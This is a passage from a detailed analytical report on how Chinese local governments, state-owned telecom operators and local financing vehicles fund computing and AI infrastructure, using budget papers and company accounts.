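The accountants and lawyers also check less than a reader might expect. For a computing center in Xuchang, a city in Henan province, neither firm vouched for the demand. The accountants concluded that income would cover the debt, assuming all of the forecast income arrived. The lawyers, whom the project company had hired, relied on the company's assurance that its documents were accurate and gave no opinion on the financial figures.

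### A computing center in Xuchang, line by line

The Xuchang project is an "edge" cloud center, a fairly small data center close to its users. The city finance bureau released a full set of revised papers in 2025, after the project's financing changed. These are the main entries:

| Entry | Xuchang edge cloud center |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | A company founded in 2021, which the city finance bureau owns through an investment group |
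| Supervising department | The city's government services and big data bureau |
| Site | A four-story building of modular containers, on the grounds of the city prosecutor's office |
| Size | 600 server racks of 8 kilowatts each, or 4.8 megawatts |
| Planned construction | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Cost | 610 million yuan |
| Special bonds | 384.6 million yuan, 63 percent of the cost |
| Bank loan | 120 million yuan, 20 percent |
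| Company's own money | 105.4 million yuan, 17 percent |
| Forecast income over 14 years | 2,979 million yuan |
| Operating costs and taxes | 2,186 million yuan |
| Principal and interest, bonds and loan together | 634 million yuan |
| Coverage ratio | 1.25 |

The budget's equipment column totals only 72.9 million yuan, mostly for power supply, cooling and other machinery. The computers are in the "other costs" column, under an entry called "cloud services" that comes to 439.6 million yuan, or 72 percent of the whole project. A separate list breaks this entry down into servers, storage, networking, security software and consulting, with about 293 million yuan for servers. An analyst who added up the equipment columns of such budgets would miss these servers.

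The list also shows that little of the project is for AI. It includes 20 sets of servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, for 11.5 million yuan, less than 2 percent of the total cost. Ten sets have eight Nvidia V100 chips each, and ten have eight Nvidia T4 chips each. If a set is one server, the center has 160 of these chips, which are models Nvidia introduced in 2017 and 2018. That is enough to analyze medical images or security video for a city, but far too few to train a leading AI model. The center is mostly an ordinary cloud data center, not an "intelligent computing center", the Chinese term for a data center built mainly with AI chips.

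The company plans to rent out 500 racks at 8,700 yuan a month each and to fill the other 100 with its own cloud servers. Those 100 racks account for 78 percent of forecast income, so the coverage ratio depends mainly on the price charged for them. To set that price, the planners looked up eight types of server on Alibaba Cloud's price page and found an average price of 275,000 yuan a year each. They assumed ten servers to a rack, took off about 30 percent and arrived at 1.9 million yuan per rack per year.

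They then kept this price unchanged for 14 years and assumed that customers would rent 70 percent of the capacity in the first year, 80 percent in the second and 90 percent from then on. Cloud providers tend to cut the price of a given amount of computing as hardware improves, so a flat price is optimistic unless the company keeps buying new servers. The forecast includes 132 million yuan a year for maintaining the cloud equipment, 30 percent of its original cost, and this money might pay for replacements. A harder problem is that the forecast requires about 1,000 servers in the 100 racks, but the equipment list has 350 sets and doesn't give the number of servers in a set.

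The ratio would fall to 1 if total income came in 5 to 7 percent below the forecast and costs other than tax stayed the same. Even on the official forecast, which puts the ratio above 1 over the whole period, the center could not meet all its payments from its own income every year. In its first year of operation it would have 22.6 million yuan left for repayment and owe 49.7 million, so the company plans to advance it 35 million.

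The company had better evidence of demand for the plain racks than for its own cloud servers. The local branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, had agreed to take 300 of the 500 racks, and an IT company from Fujian province had agreed to take 100. For the cloud servers, the company listed 15 possible customers but had preliminary contracts with only two, the Fujian company and another China Mobile subsidiary.

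The list of possible customers is still one of the few places that show what the computing is for. It gives language recognition and running large AI models as the needs of iFlytek, a voice-recognition company, and includes training large models among those of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. Neither company had signed anything. China Mobile had, but a telecom company can rent racks on to its own customers, who would not appear in the city's papers.

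Three bonds issued between July and September 2024 supplied 358 million yuan of the computing center's special-bond money. The remaining 26.6 million came from bonds that Henan had sold years earlier for other projects: 23.7 million from 2018 and 3.0 million from a 2020 bond for "social programs". The city openly reassigned this money to the center in December 2024, but anyone who had sorted the older bonds by their original purpose would have counted it under those other purposes.

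The first approval, in February 2023, listed special bonds and government budget money as the sources of funding. In March 2025 the local planning office approved a new version that replaced the budget money with a bank loan and the company's own funds. The cash flow table in the revised papers still labels the company's share, 105.4 million yuan, "fiscal funds". The project papers don't show whether the company earned this money, borrowed it or received it from the city. The bank had approved a credit line of 375 million yuan, about three times what the funding plan required, but the company promised to draw no more than 120 million for the project.

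The papers show where the center is, who was to buy the equipment and how much it was expected to cost. They contain little about who would use the computing power or for what. They list only planned purchases, so a researcher would need the company's tender notices, its accounts or a site visit to learn which servers it bought.

### An AI platform among parking spaces and drains

The Longyang project is harder to read because it combines many different things. It cost 823.9 million yuan, with 390 million from special bonds, 373.9 million from the company and 60 million from the budget. The sponsor is a local digital industry company, and the supervising department is the district's housing and construction bureau. The Longyang plan covers:

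- a command center
- a city data center, with software platforms for connected devices, video management and a digital model of the city
- a platform of AI algorithms for analyzing video
- 2,000 "smart" lampposts, 4,500 parking spaces and 1,300 vehicle chargers
- dredging, new channels and storm drains to prevent flooding

The budget does not give the cost of any of these. One table lists 691.8 million yuan as "platform system hardware", and another lists the same sum as "engineering costs". The tax calculation treats all of it as building and installation work, with nothing for equipment. The AI platform could therefore have cost a few million yuan or a few hundred million.

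In the income forecast, an unnamed company rents all the software platforms together for up to 10 million yuan a year. This would bring in 166 million yuan by 2044, or 17 percent of total income. Chargers and parking would supply 69 percent and in effect pay for the flood works, which earn nothing. If the rent reflects the platforms' value, AI is a small part of the project.

The Longyang forecast is optimistic about use. It assumes that each of the 1,300 chargers will eventually serve an average of 1.7 cars a day. But its assumed interest rate of 4.8 percent looks too high, since Xuchang's three new bonds in 2024 carried rates between 2.2 and 2.5 percent. At 2.5 percent, Longyang's coverage ratio would be about 1.46 with the same income. The ratio depends on how cautious or optimistic the assumptions are, so comparing two projects' ratios is of little use without reading both forecasts.

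Searching project names for words such as "smart" or "intelligent" would not solve the problem. In Pingdingshan, another city in Henan, a city-owned company is building a "smart cold-chain logistics park" for 1.675 billion yuan, which is a wholesale food market with cold storage, offices and parking. The budget for "intelligent systems" is 28 million yuan, under 2 percent of the total, and includes no separate entry for computing.

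The Pingdingshan project also changed after its first approval. Its cost rose by 26 percent, its planned bond money fell from 990 million to 745 million yuan, and the revised plan included a new 580 million yuan bank loan. Some of the revised figures are inconsistent. For one plot, the design table lists 55 car chargers, but the budget covers 750.

### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office found problems with 132.6 billion yuan of special-bond money in nine provinces. Some local governments had inflated a project's expected income so that it would pass the coverage test. Others had left the money idle or diverted it to purposes the bond did not allow.

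The total combines very different faults, so it doesn't measure how much money was stolen or wasted. For example, a city that exaggerated its parking income may still have built the car park. The total also can't be scaled up to the whole country, because the nine provinces are less than a third of China's provincial-level regions and the auditors may have chosen them because they expected trouble.

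Each kind of fault causes a different error in measuring AI spending. Inflated income mainly makes the coverage ratio weak evidence that customers want the computing. Officials know that a project needs a ratio above 1, so a data center's ratio of 1.25 shows that its planners found assumptions that would pass.

Provinces report bonds when they sell them, but the money can sit idle for months before it reaches the project company, which may order the servers later still. The total value of bonds issued for computing in a given year can therefore overstate what local governments spent on it that year, even if they eventually spend every yuan as promised.

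Diversion is the most serious problem, because it can't be detected from the project papers. A filing for a computing center shows that a local government asked for money for computers, but not that anyone bought them. Money raised for other projects can also be spent on computing, as Xuchang's use of the 2018 and 2020 bonds shows, though in that case the city reported the change.

Even when a filing is honest, the bond's total is usually a poor measure of how much will be spent on AI. Counting all the special-bond money in the Xuchang and Longyang projects as AI spending would give 775 million yuan, but the only AI hardware priced separately in either budget is 11.5 million yuan of GPU servers in Xuchang. Actual AI spending is higher than that, because it includes Longyang's video platform and some share of the buildings, power and networks, but it can't be calculated from the published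 papers. Since December 2024 local governments have been allowed to use special bonds for a wider range of projects, which makes it more important to read the equipment lists as well as the titles.

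## 2022 to 2026: state-owned companies build computing centers on their own accounts

In 2022 China began a program called "East Data, West Computing" to build eight computing hubs. Four are in or near large population centers: the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where inland data centers are to process work from the crowded eastern coast.

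In October 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other agencies issued a national *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. It set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing by 2025, with 35 percent of it for AI. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The plan also called for closer review of new projects in areas where data centers were less than half full.

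One of the agencies behind the plan was the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the largest central state-owned companies, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. These three big telecom operators have built data centers across the country, largely with money from their phone and internet customers. That spending does not appear in any of the four budget accounts.

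### What the 43.5 billion yuan covers

Che's *China invests US$6.1 billion in data centre infrastructure* reports that China had invested 43.5 billion yuan in the eight hubs. The figure came from a 2024 speech by the head of the government's National Data Bureau. Che describes it as direct government investment and adds that other investors, some of them private, had put in more than 200 billion yuan.

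Both sums are running totals to the end of June 2024, so the direct investment averaged roughly 20 billion yuan a year. Che doesn't say what the money bought or who paid it, and "direct investment" may not mean budget money. If state-owned companies built some of the facilities, their spending could be counted in the 43.5 billion, the 200 billion or both.

The smaller sum is probably too low to be the full cost of the hubs' data centers. The hubs had room for 1.95 million server racks, of which about 1.2 million were in place. The computing center in Xuchang gives a rough price per rack. It cost about 170 million yuan, excluding servers and other cloud equipment, for 600 racks of 8 kilowatts each. That is roughly 89,000 yuan per 2.5 kilowatts, the capacity of China Mobile's standard rack. At that price, 1.2 million standard racks would cost about 107 billion yuan, excluding servers. This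 is only a check on the order of magnitude, because some of the racks must have been there before 2022 and large data centers may be cheaper to build.

In 2025, the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom together spent about 43 billion yuan on computing, as much as the program's reported direct investment over more than two years. The two figures can't be added or subtracted, because the operators also build outside the hubs.

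### Why this spending appears in no budget

The state capital operations account records the profits that state-owned enterprises hand over and the support they receive, but not what they borrow, earn or invest.

Little of China Mobile's money reaches the state capital operations account. According to the company's *2025 Annual Results*, its operations generated 232.9 billion yuan in cash in 2025, and it spent 150.9 billion on equipment and buildings. Its dividends for the year came to 103.5 billion yuan, of which about 71 billion was for its state-owned parent group. The parent pays a share of its own profits to the treasury, and only that payment counts as revenue in the account.

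If China Mobile bought 10 billion yuan of servers and wrote off their cost over five years, its yearly profit before tax would fall by 2 billion yuan, minus whatever the servers earned. The treasury might receive slightly less in tax and profit payments, but the purchase would not appear in any budget table.

The three operators' capital spending in 2025, which falls outside the official budget, was 285.5 billion yuan. That is more than the 265 billion yuan that the state capital operations account spent nationwide on all purposes.

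Changes in the account's revenue also do not reliably show how much companies invest. The central government's part of that revenue rose by 73.3 percent in 2025, to 390 billion yuan, which the Ministry of Finance attributes to a decision to collect a larger share of profits. Revenue could also fall while investment grows. China Unicom (2026) reported a 34.6 percent fall in net profit for the first half of 2026, because of a change in value-added tax and the timing of staff benefits. Lower profits in 2026 would tend to reduce what the company's parent pays in 2027, however much the company spends on computing.

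The operators rely less on debt than the local financing vehicles do. China Mobile had only 9.7 billion yuan of bank and other borrowings at the end of 2025, against assets of more than 2 trillion yuan. Tracking debt would therefore miss most of its investment in computing.

### What the three operators spend

All three operators are cutting their total capital spending and shifting more of what remains to computing. The figures below are in billions of yuan. Most come from Ning's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power Amid AI Boom*, and China Telecom's 2026 plan comes from Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026).

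| Operator | Total, 2025 | Computing, 2025 | Total planned, 2026 | Computing planned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 150.9 | About 23.3 | 136.6 | 37.8 |
| China Telecom | 80.4 | About 20 | 73 | Sharply higher than in 2025 |
| China Unicom | 54.2 | Not disclosed | About 50 | About 17.5 |

China Mobile's 2025 computing figure follows from its planned increase of 62.4 percent. China Unicom's 2026 figure is 35 percent of its planned total.

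Total spending was already falling in 2025. China Mobile's fell 8 percent from about 164 billion yuan in 2024, and China Telecom's fell 14 percent from about 94 billion. Ning's computing figures begin in 2025, so they don't show how much of the 2024 spending went to computing.

Even if China Telecom's computing spending stayed at its 2025 level, the three operators would spend about 75 billion yuan on computing in 2026. That is almost 18 percent of the central government's science and technology budget for the year. It is also about 8 percent of the 932 billion yuan of AI investment that Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects for 13 large Chinese companies, including private ones.

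By mid-2026 the operators had spent a little under half of their planned totals. China Telecom's capital spending for the half-year was 32.4 billion yuan, according to its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). China Mobile's was about 61 billion yuan, up from about 58 billion a year earlier, calculated by subtracting its free cash flow from its operating cash flow. To stay within its plan, China Mobile would have to spend about 18 percent less in the second half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

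Whether any of this counts as state spending is a matter of judgment. The state controls the companies, and SASAC helped write the national computing plan. But other shareholders own about 31 percent of China Mobile, and its customers provide most of the money. The company also says it uses more than 90 percent of the AI computing capacity it has in service, so a private operator might also have found much of this investment worthwhile. "State-controlled investment" is a better description than "government spending", and an estimate of public AI money should list it separately.

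### Three companies, three meanings of computing

The operators' published definitions are based on lines of business, not kinds of equipment. China Mobile's "computing services" are data centers, cloud computing and cloud applications, including an online file storage service with 210 million monthly users. Its "AI services" include data algorithms and robotics, but also digital culture and online shopping. Because the category is this broad, its 2025 revenue of 90.8 billion yuan is a poor measure of how much AI the company sold.

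China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) put revenue from "intelligent computing services" at 5.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 10 percent of the 52.9 billion from all computing services. Intelligent computing accounted for 46 percent of the growth in computing revenue.

China Mobile divides most of its capital spending plan into communications, computing and smart networks. It uses the term "computing network" broadly. The paragraph on it in the 2025 results covers AI chips and data center racks, but also the fiber-optic backbone that links provinces, so some of the 37.8 billion yuan could pay for cables.

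China Telecom reported that its "Intelligence Business", which covers computing power, platforms, data, models and intelligent applications, earned 31.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. It also reported 61.8 billion yuan of cloud revenue, at least 30.7 billion of which must have come from outside the Intelligence Business. The two categories may overlap, so adding them could count some revenue twice.

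China Unicom said its computing business made up 15.4 percent of revenue in 2025, while "strategic emerging industries" contributed more than 86 percent. Since computing is such a small part of that share, the broader category must include a great deal of ordinary telecom business.

These differences make rankings of the companies by computing share unreliable. The gap between China Unicom's 35 percent and China Mobile's 28 percent for 2026 could reflect different priorities or different ways of classifying the same kinds of purchases.

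### What the capital spending figures leave out

The listed companies are subsidiaries of unlisted state-owned groups. China Mobile Limited, for example, publishes accounts that cover itself and its subsidiaries, but not its parent, China Mobile Communications Group. If the parent or another of the parent's subsidiaries bought a computing cluster, the purchase would not appear in the listed company's accounts. News reports often fail to distinguish between the listed companies and their parents. Ning names the parent groups but gives the listed companies' figures.

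The audited accounts of China Mobile's listed company combine servers with base stations and cables. Accounting rules require a company to report the results of its main segments, but China Mobile treats its entire business as one segment. The amount for computing networks is therefore management's own breakdown. China Telecom similarly uses the term "digital information infrastructure" for everything from 5G and satellites to data centers.

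**Rented computing** is harder to trace. China Mobile reported 92.5 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2025 and 112.7 in June 2026, but both totals include rented machines as well as those it built. Under accounting rules, a long lease of particular machines goes on the balance sheet, while rent on a short lease is an operating expense. A contract to buy computing by the hour may not count as a lease, in which case it would be a service cost.

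China Mobile's accounts put some limits on this spending. Its payments for short-term leases and low-value equipment, which cover every kind of asset, fell from 11.2 billion yuan in 2024 to 9.4 billion in 2025. The value of its longer leases also fell, to 77.7 billion yuan, and fell again in the first half of 2026. These entries show no sign of a surge in leased computing. But the company also spent 78.9 billion yuan on "business support" in the first half of 2026, and that sum could include contracts for computing services.

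Renting also creates a risk of double counting. In Xuchang, for example, the planned rent on China Mobile's 300 racks is about 31 million yuan a year. That rent would be an expense in China Mobile's accounts, while the center's construction cost is in the city's special-bond papers. Adding the two would count part of the same facility twice.

China Telecom had 91 EFLOPS of computing capacity at the end of 2025 but owned only 46. In June 2026 it reported 118.8 EFLOPS of "self-owned and accessed" computing, which includes other organizations' machines connected to its scheduling platform, so the same machine could be counted in both its owner's total and China Telecom's. The three operators' figures for the end of 2025 add up to 228.5 EFLOPS, more than twice the roughly 105 EFLOPS of AI computing that MIIT wanted nationwide, but the comparison is unreliable. Some machines may be counted twice,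 and a chip can do more calculations a second at lower numerical precision. China Mobile specifies the precision it uses, but MIIT doesn't specify one for its main target.

**Joint ventures with cities** can hold machines and debt that do not appear on an operator's balance sheet. Suppose China Mobile and a city set up a computing company with 1 billion yuan of capital, of which China Mobile pays 300 million for a 30 percent stake. The new company borrows another 2 billion and buys 3 billion yuan of machines. If China Mobile has influence over the company but does not control it, its balance sheet includes only the 300 million, as an investment. The machines and the loan are on the joint venture's balance sheet. At the end of 2025, China Mobile had 214 billion yuan of such investments in many kinds of businesses, all combined in one line of its balance sheet.

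Capital spending also excludes research salaries and stakes in AI companies, such as China Telecom's investments in two designers of AI chips. China Telecom spent 5.2 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, covering networks, quantum technology and security as well as AI models.

The telecom operators are among the easier state-owned companies to study. Defense and electronics groups such as China Electronics Technology Group have research institutes outside their listed subsidiaries, and these institutes publish little about what they buy.

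### From 136.6 billion yuan to the AI chips

China Mobile's plan for 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn from one of the more detailed disclosures. The first five amounts below come from the plan, either directly or by subtraction, while the last two rest on assumptions.

| Step | Billion yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 136.6 | Company plan |
| Communications networks | 79.2 | Company plan |
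| Smart networks | 8.9 | Company plan |
| Spending outside the three network categories | 10.7 | Remainder |
| Computing networks | 37.8 | Company plan |
| AI servers | 3.8 to 27.2 | 10 to 72 percent of computing networks |
| AI chips | 1.9 to 20.4 | Half to three-quarters of the cost of AI servers |

The low estimate assumes that AI servers make up 10 percent of computing investment, the same as intelligent computing's share of computing revenue. This is probably too low, because China Mobile is investing for growth. The high estimate uses a figure from Xuchang, where servers, storage, networking and software took 72 percent of the budget, and assumes that all of it goes to AI servers. This is probably too high, because the company still needs ordinary servers for its cloud business.

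In a middle estimate based on intelligent computing's 46 percent share of revenue growth, AI servers would cost about 17 billion yuan, and the chips in them roughly 9 to 13 billion.

The company's growth in capacity provides a separate check on these estimates. China Mobile added about 20 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. If an average chip provided 0.0005 EFLOPS and cost 150,000 yuan, the increase would require about 40,000 chips costing 6 billion yuan. A full year at the same pace would cost 12 billion yuan, close to the middle case. But chips differ widely in price and speed, and China Mobile rented some of this capacity, so the agreement may be partly luck.

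The range of 2 to 20 billion yuan covers only what China Mobile buys through its computing budget. AI chips in smart networks, rented machines and joint ventures would add to it. The total still sets a useful limit. A secret 50 billion yuan chip purchase would exceed the 37.8 billion yuan labeled computing and force visible cuts elsewhere, unless the company also misreported its total or bought the chips through another company.

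Audited accounts make it harder for a company to maintain a false total for capital spending, because the figure has to be consistent with cash flow, depreciation and the value of equipment. China Mobile's auditor gave an unqualified opinion on the 2025 accounts. The company's accounts also give early signs of new building. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the value of its construction in progress rose from 61.8 billion to 89.4 billion yuan. The increase could come from unfinished data centers or from 5G stations that the company plans to complete by the end of the year.

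Other documents can narrow the range for AI chips. State-owned operators usually buy servers in bulk through public tenders. The tender notices often list the type and number of servers, and the results name the winning suppliers and sometimes give their prices. Stock exchange rules require listed companies to disclose certain large contracts and transactions with their parent groups. An unlisted parent that sells bonds to the public must publish a prospectus with accounts for the whole group, which can show assets held outside the listed subsidiary.

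Tender results can differ from what a company buys. The company may sign a two-year framework agreement and then order fewer servers than it announced, or it may buy some machines without a public tender. A researcher would have to match the tender results with later deliveries and avoid counting the same servers twice, at signing and at delivery.

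## 2023 to 2026: indebted financing vehicles turn to computing and technology

Unlike China's telecom operators, most local government financing vehicles can't pay for AI servers out of revenue from customers. They began by building roads and sewers, and they still earn very little. Many are now moving into data centers and technology investment, even though Beijing wants all financing vehicles closed or converted into ordinary companies by the end of June 2027. That policy is part of the reason for the move, because a vehicle has to show that it runs a real business to avoid being closed.

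### The 10 trillion yuan debt swap

In November 2024 Beijing approved a plan to replace about 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt with official local government bonds. Local governments received 6 trillion yuan of extra bond quota for 2024 to 2026. The other 4 trillion comes from the regular special-bond quota, at 800 billion yuan a year for five years. Together these allow local governments to replace 2.8 trillion yuan of hidden debt a year through 2026, according to Yicai Global's *More Chinese Localities Commit to Wiping Out Hidden Debt This Year*.

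The technology park company in the earlier example owed its bank 600 million yuan at 6 percent. If that loan counts as hidden debt, the province can swap it by selling a bond at about 2.3 percent and lending the money to the city, which repays the bank. Yearly interest falls from 36 million yuan to about 14 million, but the city now has to pay it. S&P China Ratings' *2025年城投企业信用展望* (2024) pointed out soon after the plan's approval that swaps leave total public-sector debt unchanged. But the company can then borrow again more easily, because it no longer owes the 600 million yuan.

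### Fewer vehicles, more debt

In October 2025 the central bank governor gave the legislature two figures that suggest the financing vehicles are disappearing fast. The first two rows of this table show those figures, taken from Caixin's *China’s LGFV Crackdown Shows Results With Debt Cut by Over 60%* (2025). The other two rows come from *城投化债的成效与挑战* (2026), a study of company accounts by Luo and Fang, two analysts at Yuekai Securities.

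| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vehicles on the official list | March 2023 to September 2025 | Down 71 percent |
| Vehicles' business-related financial debt | March 2023 to September 2025 | Down 62 percent |
| Interest-bearing debt of vehicles that have sold bonds | 2025 | Up 6 percent, to 71.2 trillion yuan |
| New bonds minus repayments | 2025 | Minus 591 billion yuan |

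The counts cover different periods, but they probably differ mainly in which companies they include, since reclassified vehicles presumably drop out of the central bank's debt figure too. Luo and Fang started from more than 3,000 companies that had sold bonds and published accounts for 2025, and removed debts that parents and subsidiaries had both reported. They estimate that about 36 trillion yuan of the total is still closely linked to government credit, more than five times the official hidden debt at the end of 2025.

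The 6 percent increase was about 4 trillion yuan. It was one of the slowest in about ten years, down from 23.8 percent in 2016, so the clean-up has slowed borrowing without reversing it.

The vehicles have also shifted from bonds to bank loans. They repaid more bonds than they sold in 2025, while bank loans rose to 65.7 percent of their debt. The shift makes their spending harder to track, because bank loans come with no public prospectus.

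Most of the new money is going to large provincial economies rather than to the most indebted places. In the 12 provinces that the central government chose for debt reduction, vehicle debt grew by only 1.9 percent, and in Guizhou it fell by 1.5 percent. It grew by 8.8 percent in Zhejiang and 9.6 percent in Shandong. Six large provincial economies accounted for more than 70 percent of the sector's net new financing in 2025, according to China Chengxin International (2026), a credit rating agency.

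### What "leaving the list" means

The exit rules are in a notice known as Document 150, which circulated online without being officially published. CCXAP's *网传“150号文”明确退名单的要求* summarizes them. To leave the list, a vehicle needs the consent of two-thirds of its creditors. A creditor that objects has to produce evidence that the company still has hidden debt or still borrows for the government. The local government then judges the evidence, although it usually owns the company and wants it off the list. If a vehicle misses the June 2027 deadline, the provincial government applies for its removal.

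Different regulators keep several lists for different purposes, and the circulated text doesn't make clear which one a company has to leave. Leaving a list doesn't give a company the right to sell new bonds, because regulators still have to approve each sale and expect the company to qualify as an industrial business. In late 2024, many vehicles on neither of the two main lists still couldn't add debt because too much of their income came from government work or subsidies, according to S&P China Ratings' *“十万亿”化债，释放了什么信号* (2024). Some couldn't even sell bonds to repay old ones.

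The stock exchanges tightened their rules again in March 2025. A company must now disclose how much of its business is typical financing-vehicle work and show that its earnings cover its interest payments. The exchanges also question it more closely about whether it could turn its inventories and the money it is owed into cash.

Conversion ends a financing vehicle's role of borrowing for the government, but its owner, assets and power to invest stay the same. Converted vehicles typically become industrial investors, city service companies or managers of state capital, according to Lianhe Ratings Global (2026). Lianhe expects governments to keep rescuing those that matter to the local economy, even if they are run commercially. Lenders therefore still have some reason to expect the city to help.

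A converted financing vehicle can borrow to build a data center, and the debt is officially its own. But if the city wanted the center, chose the site and pays most of the rent, the company is arguably still borrowing for the government. Officials punish some cases of this kind. In August 2025 the finance ministry named six places, including Xiamen, Chengdu and a high-tech zone in Wuhan, where governments had made state-owned companies borrow or advance money for public projects (S&P China Ratings' *财政部通报六起隐性债务问责典型案例*, 2025).

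### Why computing appeals to these companies

Local financing vehicles have less of their old business, such as building roads and sewers, because much of China has already urbanized. About half of its people lived in cities in 2010, and 67 percent did in 2024. Beijing also prohibits the vehicles from borrowing for public projects that earn nothing. *China LGFVs shift investment focus to digital infrastructure* (Li, 2025) summarizes the rating agency Moody's view that local governments are therefore directing their vehicles toward data centers, AI applications and electric-car charging stations.

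A data center suits a converting vehicle in other ways. The company often already has land, buildings and a grid connection. Rent from tenants counts as commercial income, which should help the company pass the exchanges' tests. The project also fits national policy. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, named computing as one of six infrastructure networks to build up.

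Local officials are enthusiastic about data centers, but a place can host one without paying for it. The town of Shatian, in Guangdong province, plans a 100 billion yuan data and computing park on a barren island. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan center that local officials rate at 15 EFLOPS (Frank Chen 2026, *Backlash vs boom*). But in Inner Mongolia, China Telecom and China Mobile have 18 of the region's 44 facilities, by Li's figures. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) describes continued building in Guizhou despite high local debt. One of the best-known sites there belongs to Huawei. Financing vehicles' debt in Guizhou is falling, so companies like Huawei, China Telecom and China Mobile have probably paid for much of the construction.

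Rating agencies are cautious about vehicles that want to own computing equipment. Dagong, a Chinese agency, advises them to enter computing through supporting facilities and local applications (Fu 2026, *“六张网”与城投转型系列之一*). S&P China Ratings considers it very hard for a vehicle to become a fully competitive industrial company, because it lacks the staff and business connections (*用数据还原2025*). The agency sees running local assets and investing to attract industries to the area as more realistic paths.

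Some of the move into technology exists only on paper. Since 2024 Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset, and a vehicle may hold a lot of it, such as parking records. Recording this data could make a vehicle look much more like a technology company even if it has bought no servers. China Chengxin International's *2025年城投行业“十大”热词盘点* (2026) warns that some vehicles may use data assets to fake a conversion, either to meet regulators' targets or to raise money. In December 2025 four government bodies told companies not to record data that didn't qualify as an asset, and not to value it simply by appraisal.

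### Loans, leases and innovation bonds

Bank loans are the main source of money for financing vehicles and probably for their computing projects too. Under rules from December 2025, banks may now lend a company money to buy a minority stake in another company. For purchases that give the buyer control, they may lend up to 70 percent of the price for ten years, up from 60 percent for seven. A converted vehicle could use such a loan to buy into a chip designer, and its accounts would show only an investment and a debt unless the notes named the company.

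In autumn 2025 the three state policy banks also began putting 500 billion yuan into projects in fields that included AI, the digital economy and transport. The first project to receive money was an intercity railway, according to BOFIT, so the program's total is a poor measure of AI spending.

A leasing company can buy servers and rent them to a financing vehicle for several years, or the vehicle can buy the servers, sell them to the leasing company for cash and rent them back. Either way, the vehicle gets the servers without paying the full price at once. Luo and Fang include lease liabilities in their total of 71.2 trillion yuan but don't give a separate figure for them, so it doesn't show how many servers the vehicles have leased.

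Financing vehicles also borrow through trusts and privately arranged products, which cost more than bank loans. This debt fell nationally in 2025 but grew by 24.7 percent in Zhejiang. Luo and Fang explain that county-level companies in rich provinces like this money because it arrives quickly and has few restrictions. It is among the hardest borrowing for outsiders to link to a particular purchase.

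The most visible source of funding is the "science and technology innovation" bond. The central bank and the securities regulator promoted it in May 2025 by creating a technology section of the bond market. The central bank also set up a 200 billion yuan facility to share investors' risk (People's Bank of China 2026, *中国货币政策执行报告 2025年第四季度*). Since April 2026 several local governments have added subsidies for issuing costs and interest.

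Issuers sold 1,240 science and technology innovation bonds for 1.21 trillion yuan between January 1 and August 19, 2026, according to Xinhua's *中 과학기술 혁신 채권 248조원 육박...AI 인프라까지 지원 확대* (2026). The number of bonds rose 60 percent from the same period of 2025, but the amount raised grew only 26 percent. The average bond therefore shrank from about 1.24 billion yuan to 970 million, which suggests that smaller borrowers have joined the market.

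Most of this can't be counted as spending on AI by financing vehicles, because the issuers also include industrial companies, private businesses, venture capital firms and financial institutions, and "innovation" covers far more than AI. Moody's put the vehicles' own issuance at about 250 billion yuan as of March 2025, before the new section opened. Most of that money went into company stakes and investment funds.

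Local companies still use the bond market. In 2026 China Chengxin rated an innovation bond that the state investment company of Gulou, a district of Fuzhou, was offering privately to professional investors. Private offerings generally leave fewer public documents.

### A "token factory" in Wuxi

In August 2026 Xinhua reported that a company in Wuxi, an industrial city near Shanghai, had sold China's first innovation bond exclusively for a "token computing factory". Such a factory runs AI models itself and sells their output, instead of renting out machines as an ordinary computing center does. Tokens are the small pieces of text that the models process, and providers usually charge by the token.

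The science and innovation development group of Wuxi's high-tech zone sold the bond on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Xinhua doesn't call the group a financing vehicle, but the group fits the description of a converted one, meaning a local development company that borrows in its own name for a commercial technology project.

Xinhua's account gives the owner and the type of funding, but not the chips, the customers or the size of the bond. An analyst would most need those missing details to judge whether this is a large AI investment or a small project described in fashionable terms. The Xuchang computing center is much better documented because special-purpose bonds paid for most of it.

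In a hypothetical case similar to Wuxi's, a local company builds a token factory for 1 billion yuan, using 300 million of its own money and 700 million from a five-year bond. At 4.23 percent, the financing vehicles' average borrowing cost in 2025, interest comes to about 30 million yuan a year. The company also needs to set aside 140 million a year to repay the bond, and power and staff might cost another 100 million a year. To cover these expenses, it would have to sell about 270 million yuan of tokens every year.

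The main risk is that there may not be enough customers. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, opened a trading section for tokens in May 2026, but Lian (2026), in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, describes it as still in its early stages, with unproven volume. If sales fall short, the company can refinance the bond after five years, but its chips will be old by then. By contrast, the land that backed the vehicles' earlier loans usually rose in value while the debt was outstanding.

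### Cities pay part of the customer's bill

Many cities support demand with computing vouchers, which refund part of the price a company pays for computing time. Qingdao, in Shandong, refunds up to 20 percent, with a yearly limit of 1 million yuan for most companies and 5 million for developers of large AI models (Wang Mingming 2026, *筑牢算力底座 赋能千行百业*). Xiamen combines computing vouchers with vouchers for using AI models and pays up to 60 percent.

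The vouchers are small next to the investment they support. Hohhot budgets 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers, while its technology projects for 2026 have a planned total investment of 200 billion yuan. If Hohhot refunded 20 percent of each bill, as Qingdao does, its full voucher budget would support 250 million yuan of computing sales.

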